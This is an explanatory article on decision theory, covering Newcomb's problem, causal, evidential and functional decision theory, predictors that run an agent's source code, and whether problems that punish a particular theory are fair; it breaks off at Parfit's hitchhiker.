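# Predictors that simulate an agent's source code and punish particular decision theories

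## What are the predictor, the agents and the decision theories in these problems?

A decision theory is a proposed rule that takes a description of a situation and picks the rational choice. Philosophers compare competing decision theories using invented test cases. Many of these include a predictor, a being that forecasts what an agent (whoever or whatever has to choose) will do and sets the rewards based on that forecast before the agent chooses. Writers usually call the predictor Omega and stipulate that it tells the truth and hardly ever errs. In many of the newer cases, the agent is a computer program, and Omega makes its forecast by running the program's source code. This access lets Omega set the rewards so that agents with one particular decision theory do worse than all others, however well that theory serves them elsewhere.

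### Newcomb's problem

All these cases derive from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega, the predictor, has already predicted which the agent will choose. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all this, including how reliable Omega is.

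| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use. One-boxers then find the million in 99 cases out of 100, and two-boxers find it in one:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
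- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxers would still get more money on average if Omega were much less accurate than this. With these amounts, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

The table also supports the opposite choice. In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, because the agent gets the extra thousand whether or not the million is there. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate over these two arguments have not produced a consensus.

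### How each theory reasons

The main rival theories all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In these puzzles, dollars stand in for utility. The theories disagree about what else an agent should imagine changing when it imagines choosing differently.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its own act as evidence. It compares how much it should expect to receive given that it one-boxes with how much it should expect given that it two-boxes. These are the two averages above, $990,000 and $11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes.

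Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by its effects. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The act cannot change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent who foresees its own choice will put p at about 1%, expect $11,000 from taking both boxes against $10,000 from taking one, and take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with distinguishing the two theories in 1978, and describes the distinction as one between auspicious acts and effective acts.

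Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and it chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere the function is computed. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, though neither affects the other. The agent and Omega's model of it are related in the same way, so when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that Omega predicted two-boxing. It calculates an expected $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box.

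Yudkowsky and Soares write the three decision theories in a common notation. V is the payoff, E is its expected value, Act is the agent's physical act, and F is the output of the agent's decision function. The operator do(...), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable directly and updates only the variables it causally affects.

- EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | Act = a)
- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))
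- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

EDT and FDT both one-box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so neither the act nor the decision function affects whether the agent has it. Some defenders of EDT, including Ellery Eells, reply that an EDT agent with enough insight into its own motives would smoke, and would also two-box in Newcomb's problem. The literature on predictors mostly uses the simpler version of EDT, which one-boxes.

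FDT is also incomplete, because an agent applying the third formula must already know which parts of the world depend on its decision function, and no general method exists for finding this out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is easy to tell that an exact copy of the agent depends on this function, but hard to tell whether a program that merely resembles the agent does, and a predictor can easily produce such a program.

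Two older theories, both of which recommend one-boxing, belong to the same family. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) sets out timeless decision theory (TDT), which adds the outputs of abstract computations to a causal diagram of the world. A TDT agent chooses as if it determined the output of its own computation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent also chooses its program's output, but without first discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. In later versions of UDT, the agent selects a whole policy, which assigns a choice to every situation it might observe.

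### The agent and its world as programs

When the chooser is human, "Omega predicts the choice" leaves much unspecified. Dai's approach makes the details explicit by supposing that the agent is a piece of source code, S, which receives an input (everything the agent remembers and perceives) and returns an output (its decision). The world is a larger program, P, that calls S at one or more points. Asking what would follow from a choice then means asking how P would run if S returned one output rather than another.

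*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a similar setup, in which an environment program E() computes an outcome and an agent program A() computes a policy. The decision procedure receives descriptions of both programs. A standard technique called quining lets a program work with its own complete source code.

In this style Newcomb's problem takes a few lines:

```
def newcomb(agent):
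    prediction = agent("Newcomb")     # Omega runs the code
    if prediction == "one-box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = agent("Newcomb")         # the real choice
    if choice == "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The environment calls the agent twice with the same input. A deterministic agent must return the same answer both times, so it can receive only $1,000,000 or $1,000, not the table's other two payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0. An agent that chooses at random can receive those too, since its two answers may differ, but randomizing gives it no advantage on average over always one-boxing. If it one-boxes with probability q, it earns an average of q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is highest when q is 1.

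CDT and FDT differ over which calls an agent should imagine changing. A CDT agent holds the result of the first call fixed and varies only the second, while an FDT agent varies the function's output, which changes the result of both calls.

Neal argues that predicting a human being almost perfectly would require simulating that person's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind (one on which the right processing is enough for consciousness) the simulated person would be conscious too. Someone deliberating over the boxes could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one, and so which of the two calls in the listing they were. If they might be the first, their choice may well cause the box to be full, and Neal concludes that CDT then recommends one-boxing. This seems right, but it depends on the chooser's uncertainty. When people in this literature call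 a CDT agent a two-boxer, they mean an agent that is sure it is making the real choice.

### What Omega can look at

In the listing, Omega uses the agent's code only to find out what it returns on the problem at hand. Omega could instead set the reward by the text of the code, or by what the code returns on a different problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by drnickbone on the forum LessWrong, uses this distinction to define a fair problem as one where the reward depends on the agent's actual choices in that problem, and not on how it makes them or what it chooses in other problems.

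The text of an agent's source code is a crude basis for judging the agent, as research on games between programs that can read one another's code shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. A program known as CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two slightly different versions defect against each other. Renaming a variable would be enough to cause this. A program that runs its opponent instead of reading its code avoids the problem, because it treats any two opponents that act alike in the same way. Similarly, two agents that would make every choice identically can receive different rewards if Omega reads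 their code, but not if it runs them on the problem they face.

Outputs on other inputs fall somewhere in between. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's code, the tails branch calls a prediction of S("heads"), so the agent's payoff depends on what it would do in a situation that didn't occur. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if it would pay and $100 if it would refuse.

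Omega could also fill Newcomb's boxes according to what the agent does in a separate problem, such as the smoking lesion problem. In their simple forms, CDT has an agent two-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem, EDT has it one-box and abstain, and FDT has it one-box and smoke. Omega could therefore identify which of the three theories an agent follows by running it once in each problem, without reading its code.

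### Why the agent cannot simply simulate Omega back

The environment's code includes Omega's, so an agent that can read the one can read the other. This suggests a trick. Run Omega, learn whether the opaque box is full, and then take both boxes:

```
def peeker(problem):
    opaque = omega_fills_box(peeker)
    return "two-box"
```

`peeker` fails because it begins by running Omega, and Omega fills the box by running `peeker`. Each keeps calling the other and no call returns, so Omega never fills the box and the agent never chooses.

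Clever programming cannot fully remove the difficulty. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 post that presents the debate as a tournament between programs, traces the difficulty to the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly work out the behaviour of every other program. Deduction may fail for this reason when two programs each try to deduce the other's output.

Some programs can simulate each other without running forever. Cooper and colleagues describe one for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the opponent does. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε at 5%, a program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average. This method does not carry over directly to three players, because a program that simulates two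 opponents each time can start new simulations faster than old ones finish.

Newcomb's problem needs no device to prevent infinite regress as long as Omega simulates the agent and the agent reasons about Omega without simulating it. A deterministic agent can prove from the source code alone that it will make the same choice in Omega's simulation as in the actual problem, which is enough for an FDT agent to take one box.

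Suppose two agents with different theories meet the same Omega, and one leaves with $1,000,000 and the other with $1,000. One-boxers count the difference against the poorer agent's theory, while causal decision theorists reply that Omega set out to reward irrationality. The same dispute can arise over any problem in which a predictor has the agent's code. When should we attribute a difference in reward to the agent's theory, and when to the predictor?

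## How can a predictor punish a decision theory directly?

The most overt way for Omega to punish a decision theory is to check whether an agent runs it and pay the agent less if it does. This is direct discrimination, because the agent's theory affects its reward whatever it chooses. Yudkowsky describes a predictor that punishes "Q-agents", who follow some theory Q that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The predictor inspects an agent called Quenya and leaves the opaque box empty if she is a Q-agent. Otherwise, it puts in $1,000,000. Quenya then takes either the opaque box or both boxes. A problem on LessWrong called Discrimination has the same structure, with TDT as the punished theory.

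```
def discrimination(agent):
    if runs_hated_theory(agent):       # Omega inspects the agent
        opaque = 0
    else:
        opaque = 1000000

    choice = agent("Discrimination")   # the real choice
    if choice == "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The four possible payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the columns now stand for kinds of agent.

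| | Agent runs the hated theory | Agent runs any other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent cannot move from one column to the other by choosing differently, so every theory recommends taking both boxes. CDT does so because the choice cannot cause the box's contents to change. An EDT agent would take one box only if doing so were evidence that the box is full, but an agent that knows its own theory learns nothing more about the box from its choice. An FDT agent imagines its decision function returning a different answer, but Omega checked which function the agent runs, not what that function returns here. Yudkowsky therefore has all agents, including Q-agents, take both boxes.

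Quenya leaves with $1,000 and everyone else with $1,001,000. She had no better option, since one-boxing would have left her with nothing. Yudkowsky therefore excuses the Q-agents' poor results and notes that a predictor could punish CDT agents in the same way. He imagines the outrage if a decision theorist tried to prove Q rational with a payoff table that gave Q-theorists $1,000,000 and causal decision theorists $1,000. He argues that agents should earn their rewards by working out the consequences of their decisions, not "just for showing up".

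More cases are easy to invent. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* has a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and roving bands who beat up followers of FDT. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct. (This punishes a belief rather than a way of choosing, since someone could accept the arguments for FDT and still choose as a CDT agent would.) The example is meant to counter the claim that FDT agents always get the most utility, and it does refute that claim if the claim covers every conceivable problem. But the same kind of example can be built against any theory. As a commenter on the post's LessWrong copy pointed out, we can always construct an Omega that rewards everyone who does not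 follow a given theory and kills everyone who does.

### Rewarding a way of thinking

A predictor can also favour a method of choosing that nobody would defend as a decision theory. Yudkowsky's example is an agent who always takes the option that comes first alphabetically. In Newcomb's problem, this agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 if the options are called "one-box" and "two-box", but takes both boxes and gets $1,000 if they are called "both boxes" and "opaque box only".

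A designer can favour this agent, which picks the alphabetically first option, in two ways. The first is to make that option pay the most. An agent that maximises expected utility can then work this out, take the same option and receive the same money. The second is to pay only agents who chose alphabetically, so that a maximiser who takes the same option gets nothing. Only the second design discriminates under Yudkowsky's test, which is whether all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, regardless of the algorithm that produced it.

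An agent that expects to meet the second design has a reason to turn itself into an alphabetiser beforehand, if it can and cares only about the money. An alphabetiser never has a reason to stop being one. If it had to pick a decision theory, it would pick the first one alphabetically, and Yudkowsky jokes that no theory comes before "alphabetical".

Newcomb's problem, as Nozick published it, included a rule about how the agent decides. Yudkowsky reports that in Nozick's first footnote, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. If the coin is fair and the predictor foresees its use, the agent gets either $0 or $1,000, an average of $500. If the predictor instead treated coin-flippers like everyone else and could foresee how the coin would land, the agent would get $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, an average of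 $500,500. The rule therefore costs a coin-flipper $500,000 on average.

According to Yudkowsky, this makes the payoff in the original problem depend on how the agent chooses. If two agents both take only the opaque box, one after reasoning and the other because a coin came up heads, only the first gets the million. He removes this difference by stipulating that either the agent has no coin or the predictor can model the coin's physics well enough to predict the result.

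One could answer that flipping a coin is also a decision, so the penalty still falls on a decision. But the footnote's penalty is much milder than the hatred of Q-agents. Quenya can do nothing to avoid her penalty once the inspection has begun, while a follower of any theory can avoid the footnote's penalty by not flipping a coin, at no loss, because randomizing brings no advantage in Newcomb's problem.

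### How could Omega detect a theory?

The only difficult part of the listing above is the function `runs_hated_theory`. The simplest version compares the agent's source code with a stored copy of a program that runs the theory. CliqueBot recognises its copies this way, but renaming a variable defeats the test.

Omega could standardise the names before comparing, but two programs can do the same job in very different ways. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of bubble sort and quicksort, which put a list into the same order by different steps. An FDT agent written from scratch might match nothing in Omega's files, and so collect $1,001,000 in a problem meant to punish FDT.

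Omega could instead search for a proof that the program makes the choices a certain theory recommends. Such a proof would not depend on variable names or programming style. *Pragmatic FDT* describes a similar shift in research on programs that read one another's code. In Tennenholtz's 2004 work, cooperation depended on identical code. Ten years later, Barasz and colleagues built agents that can cooperate even when their code differs, because each one looks for a proof of how the other will act.

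Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what this approach can achieve. According to the theorem, if a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose that Omega had a perfect test for whether a program two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and applied it to this agent:

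```
def suspect(problem):
    run(M, x)             # may never finish
    return "two-box"
```

Here M can be any program and x any input to it. The agent two-boxes if M eventually stops on x and never answers if M runs forever. Omega's test would therefore reveal whether M stops on x for every M and x, which no algorithm can do.

The theorem rules out only a test that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program, so Omega can use a weaker one. It could empty the box only when it finds a proof that the agent runs the targeted theory, and leave the box full in doubtful cases. It could also turn away any agent that takes more than an hour to choose. If every remaining agent is sure to answer, Omega can run any one of them once to learn what it does in Newcomb's problem. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain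 line.

Establishing that an agent follows a theory in every problem is much harder. Even if two programs always give an answer, no general method can decide whether they agree on all of infinitely many possible inputs. Testing one input after another will eventually expose any disagreement, but no finite number of matching answers proves that the programs always agree. For FDT, Omega would also need a full list of correct answers, and the theory is not yet complete enough to supply one.

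In practice, then, Omega would probably use test cases and have to infer the agent's decision theory from its behaviour. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends trying a wide variety of inputs, looking especially for one on which two programs give different outputs, and provisionally treating the programs as equivalent over the tested range if none turns up. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem together distinguish the simple forms of CDT, EDT and FDT, but they would not distinguish an FDT agent from a program that merely stores the answers "one-box" and "smoke".

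There may not always be a fact about which decision theory an agent runs. Bentham's Bulldog quotes an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill about two calculators that differ only in that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator works out a sum and then reverses its sign. But if its makers use the sign the other way round, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm the second calculator runs depends on how we interpret its display. *Pragmatic FDT* replies that the outputs match perfectly once we relabel them, and that this is enough to treat the algorithms as the same for practical purposes. Omega could adopt that rule too, since it only needs some way of sorting agents. If MacAskill is right, however, which theory Omega is punishing is partly a matter of convention.

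### Paying for a choice in a different problem

Omega can avoid most of these difficulties by testing a single choice and basing the reward on it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2022) calls his version Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would two-box there, and nothing if the agent would one-box.

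```
def revenge(agent):
    if agent("Newcomb") == "two-box":   # a different problem
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = agent("Revenge")           # the real choice
    if choice == "one-box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

Once the boxes are in place, everyone should take both. Agents who would one-box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,000, and agents who would two-box get $1,001,000, so CDT agents do better than EDT and FDT agents. Schwarz uses Newcomb's Revenge to argue against the proposal that we should all commit now to one-boxing in case we ever meet Newcomb's problem. The proposal assumes that this commitment makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem, but it also makes a difference in Newcomb's Revenge.

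Bentham's Bulldog uses a simpler version with no second choice. The agent receives one box, which holds $1,000,000 if the agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing if it would one-box.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, calls the new predictor Omicron and argues that an FDT agent need not lose to it. Two runs of the agent's code affect the reward. One is inside Omicron, where the simulated copy is told that it faces Newcomb's problem, and the other is the real choice.

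| | Simulated copy one-boxes | Simulated copy two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent one-boxes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If both runs have full information, FDT recommends two-boxing in both, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000. FDT does badly only if the simulated copy believes it is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* therefore attributes the loss to deception, which can defeat any theory. Suppose an agent hears that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Agents using CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. An agent using "Bad Decision Theory", which always does the opposite of what CDT recommends, gets $10.

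A commenter asked how the simulated copy could know that its answer matters to Omicron. If it knew that it was a simulation, its answer would no longer show what the agent does in a real Newcomb's problem. The post's author replied that the copy only needs to know that it might be a simulation. The real agent is equally unsure, and both have accurate beliefs about which simulations exist. The commenter objected that the copy would need some clue about the real problem to one-box when it is Newcomb's and two-box when it is Newcomb's Revenge, and that this clue would reveal that it was a simulation.

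The code supports the commenter. Both `newcomb` and `revenge` call `agent("Newcomb")`, and a deterministic agent must return the same answer each time, so it cannot one-box for Omega and two-box in Omicron's simulation.

The answer accepts this consequence. For example, a small Newcomb's problem might have stakes of $1 and $1,000, while a version of Newcomb's Revenge has stakes of $1 million and $1 billion and depends on the agent's choice in the small problem. An FDT agent that cares equally about both will two-box in the small problem, giving up about $1,000 there for the sake of $1 billion. FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent might be in and how much weight each has.

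We can do the same calculation with the original amounts. Let w be the probability that the agent is dealing with Omicron rather than Omega, and suppose that both predict perfectly. The agent takes both boxes if it finds itself in Newcomb's Revenge, so only its answer to "Newcomb" remains to be settled:

- One-box: (1 − w) × $1,000,000 + w × $1,000
- Two-box: (1 − w) × $1,000 + w × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better as long as w is below about 49.97%. An FDT agent that correctly believes Omicron is rare will therefore one-box, and if it meets Omicron anyway, it will leave with $1,000. The reply does show that an FDT agent wins if it knows that Newcomb's Revenge is the only problem it could be in, but the agent can lose without holding any false belief about how common each problem is.

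The commenter also doubted that agents would have accurate beliefs about which simulations exist. People are unlikely to meet such predictors. AI systems might, but their prior beliefs about these predictors are not guaranteed to be correct.

Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world, we cannot tell which of the two problems an agent is more likely to face. A reader replied in 2023 that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's character, which resembles Newcomb's problem. The reader added that vengeful demons are rare, which would make w small and one-boxing the better policy.

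Schwarz also denies that Newcomb's Revenge is any less fair than Newcomb's problem, because he thinks each predictor gives $1,000,000 to agents with the disposition it favours. But in Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts the choice the agent is about to make, while an agent in Newcomb's Revenge may never face the problem that determines its reward.

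## Does Newcomb's problem already punish a decision theory?

Quenya loses $1,000,000 because a predictor punishes agents who use her decision theory, and nobody counts the loss against the theory. Causal decision theorists defend CDT the same way in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent can do nothing to fill the box once Omega has left it empty. If this defense works, Newcomb's problem punishes CDT, and one-boxers cannot use their winnings as evidence for EDT or FDT.

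### The causal theorists' defence

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. As Gibbard and Harper (1978) present the argument in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, both groups want to be millionaires and one-boxers usually succeed, so one-boxing must be the rational choice. Gibbard and Harper conclude instead that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays a lot for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

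David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because no million was there when they chose. He prefers to say that Omega "pre-rewards" irrationality, since "rewards" might suggest that the irrational act causes the payment.

Lewis then considers whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too, and concludes, with regret, that they don't. Suppose the predictor changes sides. He announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. With the usual amounts, EDT favours one-boxing if it makes the million more probable than two-boxing does by over 0.001, and favours two-boxing if the difference is smaller. Lewis tries each possibility:

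- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then one-boxing is nearly conclusive evidence that the million is there. EDT therefore recommends it, and it isn't irrational.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, then two-boxing is nearly conclusive evidence of the million and brings $1,000 as well. EDT recommends it, so it isn't irrational either.
- If the two choices tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so they don't tie.

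No such predictor is possible. EDT agents can never be where CDT agents are in Newcomb's problem, sure at the time of choosing that the choice their theory condemns is the one that pays. Some people objected that an agent who is certain of following EDT could infer that there is no million and take both boxes. Lewis replied that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what he will do. He calls the dispute a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money proves. (His argument covers only predictors who reward a choice. It gives EDT no protection from one who inspects agents and pays by theory.)

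James Joyce illustrates the causal defence with two people, Irene and Rachel, in a passage of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that Yudkowsky quotes. Irene turns down $1,000 and has $1,000,000 in her account, because a psychologist predicted that she would refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and has nothing else. Rachel says that she is the type who takes the money, that the psychologist knew it, and that $1,000 was therefore the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. She still thinks that people of either type should take the $1,000.

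In Yudkowsky's analysis, Rachel wishes only to be someone who one-boxes, whether or not she shares Irene's genes or reasons. In this problem, then, the way to have Irene's options is to be someone who makes Irene's choice.

### Payoffs that depend only on choices

Yudkowsky agrees that the poorer agent is not always the less rational one. He counts a loss against an agent only if the agent loses systematically and foresees the loss, and even these conditions are not sufficient. In the smoking lesion problem, people with the lesion do worse on average than people without it, and can foresee this, but they would do worse whether or not they smoked. Their loss therefore gives them reason to wish for healthier arteries, but not for a different decision theory.

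He argues that in Newcomb's problem the difference comes from the choice itself. The rows of the payoff table are choices, and anyone who one-boxes gets the million, whatever the reason, if we set aside Nozick's footnote about coin-flippers.

Yudkowsky uses an invented medical case to show why we can't check for this by looking at whether people who made the same choice in the past got the same payoff. In his example, people choose between two vaccines, A and B. Each vaccine makes them ill for a while, and how long depends on which of two genotypes they have.

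| | Takes vaccine A | Takes vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype G<sub>A</sub> | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Genotype G<sub>B</sub> | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

Nearly everyone has taken A and been ill for a week. A few people took B and were ill for a month, but by coincidence they all had genotype G<sub>A</sub>. The vaccine alone therefore seems to determine how long people are ill, and A looks better. Avoiding B isn't foolish while nobody knows about the genotypes. Once everyone knows, taking A is sensible for people with G<sub>A</sub> and foolish for people with G<sub>B</sub>, even though both groups are ill for a week.

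Yudkowsky therefore examines the mechanism, the full procedure that determines what each agent receives, rather than the record. He calls a problem decision-determined if this procedure uses no fact about the agent except its decision-type. An agent's decision-type is the choice it makes, being the agent it is, in a decision it actually faces at some point in the problem. The vaccine problem doesn't meet this definition, because its mechanism uses genotypes. Newcomb's problem does, because its mechanism uses only the agent's decision-type, first when Omega fills the box at 7 a.m. and again when the agent makes its choice at 8 a.m.

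Omega can use chance and still treat all one-boxers alike. If it fills the box for each one-boxer with a probability of 90%, two of them may leave with different amounts, but both had the same chance of a full box.

Causal decision theorists can make the stricter demand that a problem be action-determined, meaning that its mechanism refers only to acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem fails this test at 7 a.m., when the agent has not yet acted.

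| Problem | What affects the payoff, apart from chance | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons that pay different sums | The button the agent presses | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | The agent's choice, and Omega's forecast of that choice | No | Yes |
| Smoking lesion | The agent's choice, and whether it has the lesion | No | No |
| Discrimination | The agent's choice, and its decision theory | No | No |
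| Newcomb's Revenge | The agent's choice, and what it would do in a Newcomb's problem it may never face | No | No |

Yudkowsky grants that there is "a scent of justice" in holding agents responsible only for what they have done. He explains that CDT does well under that rule because an agent in an action-determined problem can influence its payoff only through the effects of its acts. CDT counts exactly those effects, so no other agent can do better. Once a predictor responds in advance to an agent's decision-type, a CDT agent has to treat its own decision-type as part of the background, like a gene, as Rachel does when she describes herself.

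Yudkowsky's wider class of problems allows someone to respond to a choice before the agent makes it, but it doesn't let the mechanism use extra facts about the agent. The agent makes the same number of choices in both classes, and those choices determine the outcome.

### Gloria

Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Gloria, who does as well as possible on every decision-determined problem, to show what an agent must do to succeed across this wider class. She works out the average payoff for each decision-type and makes the choice that matches the type with the highest average. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so she one-boxes.

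No agent can beat Gloria on average. The mechanism uses no fact about an agent except its decision type d, so every agent of type d has the same average payoff, V(d). Gloria has the type for which V(d) is highest.

A CDT agent can match Gloria in Newcomb's problem if it hears about the problem early enough to bind itself to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction, whereas Gloria needs no warning. Yudkowsky also describes Reena, a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions but expects to face such problems without warning. By CDT's own standard, Reena's best resolution is to do whatever Gloria would do, and once she has made it she is Gloria for practical purposes. Yudkowsky says that CDT agents who expect decision-determined problems would wish to be like Gloria, but he does not say that this proves her rational.

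Yudkowsky explains why CDT falls behind by describing another agent, Randy, who has two buttons. The brown one pays $1,000. The orange one pays $10,000 but cancels a pending $1,000,000 deposit to his account. If Randy knows about the deposit but leaves it out of his deliberations, he presses the orange button and does far worse than anyone who counts it. Yudkowsky thinks that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem makes a similar omission, because it knows that its decision-type settled what is in the box but gives this no weight. Causal theorists can fairly object that the cases differ on the disputed point, since Randy's button causes his loss, while two-boxing doesn't cause the box to be empty.

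The result about Gloria also depends heavily on her "full knowledge" of the problem. She has to know that the problem is decision-determined, how often the predictor errs, what would happen to agents of other types and, above all, which events depend on her decision-type. FDT has no general method for finding out which events those are. An agent that knew only how past players had fared could make the same kind of mistake as someone misled by the vaccine record. Gloria is unbeaten because Yudkowsky gives her the correct table and has her pick the largest entry. He intends TDT to agree with her whenever it has such a table, but a theory also needs a way to produce one. Some problems also pass his test but still single out one theory.

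### Does Omega punish rational agents or two-boxers?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, and that an agent need only predictably take one box to collect the million. They accept that a problem is unfair if it pays agents according to their decision procedure, since agents may be unable to choose which procedure they run. But they think agents can choose how they act.

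That contrast is hard to draw for an agent that is a fixed program, because its code determines both its act and its decision procedure, and the agent didn't write that code. To maintain the contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares need a sense in which a deterministic program still chooses its output by computing it. FDT provides one, but a causal decision theorist need not accept it.

They also examine the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. This can explain an isolated success by a theory we already have grounds to reject. The alphabetical rule gives bad answers almost everywhere, and an EDT agent gives up smoking for no benefit in the lesion problem. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) likewise holds that the riches of EDT agents do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise. But FDT agents one-box and smoke, so the lesion problem provides no independent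 evidence against them. Anyone who dismisses their million as a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

Gibbard and Harper argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem share a structure, so a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problems differ even by CDT's standard. They imagine making a CDT agent two offers, one that would bind it to one-box before Omega predicts and another that would bind it to abstain from smoking before any cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because it makes getting the million much more likely, and rejects the second because abstaining would not improve its chances of survival.

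They do differ, but causal theorists have an explanation that is consistent with two-boxing. A commitment made before the prediction causes the box to be full, while a choice made afterwards does not. Schwarz says that everyone agrees about what to do if, before the prediction, you can decide how you will choose, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't let you do this. He adds that when causal and evidential theorists are given the same options, the causal theorists always end up with $1,000 more.

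### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky considers a more general objection. The purpose of choosing is to compare the effects of possible acts and bring about good ones, but a predictor who responds to the choice in advance gives it an influence unrelated to that purpose. This is like paying people for believing that the sky is green. Beliefs exist to guide action, and if they also triggered payments directly, people with all sorts of warped beliefs would prosper without being any more rational.

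Yudkowsky replies with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car has broken down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver stops. You have no money with you but promise him a reward once you are home. You cannot lie convincingly, and you know that you never do what will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying will be worse for you, so you know that you won't pay. The driver can tell, and he leaves you there.

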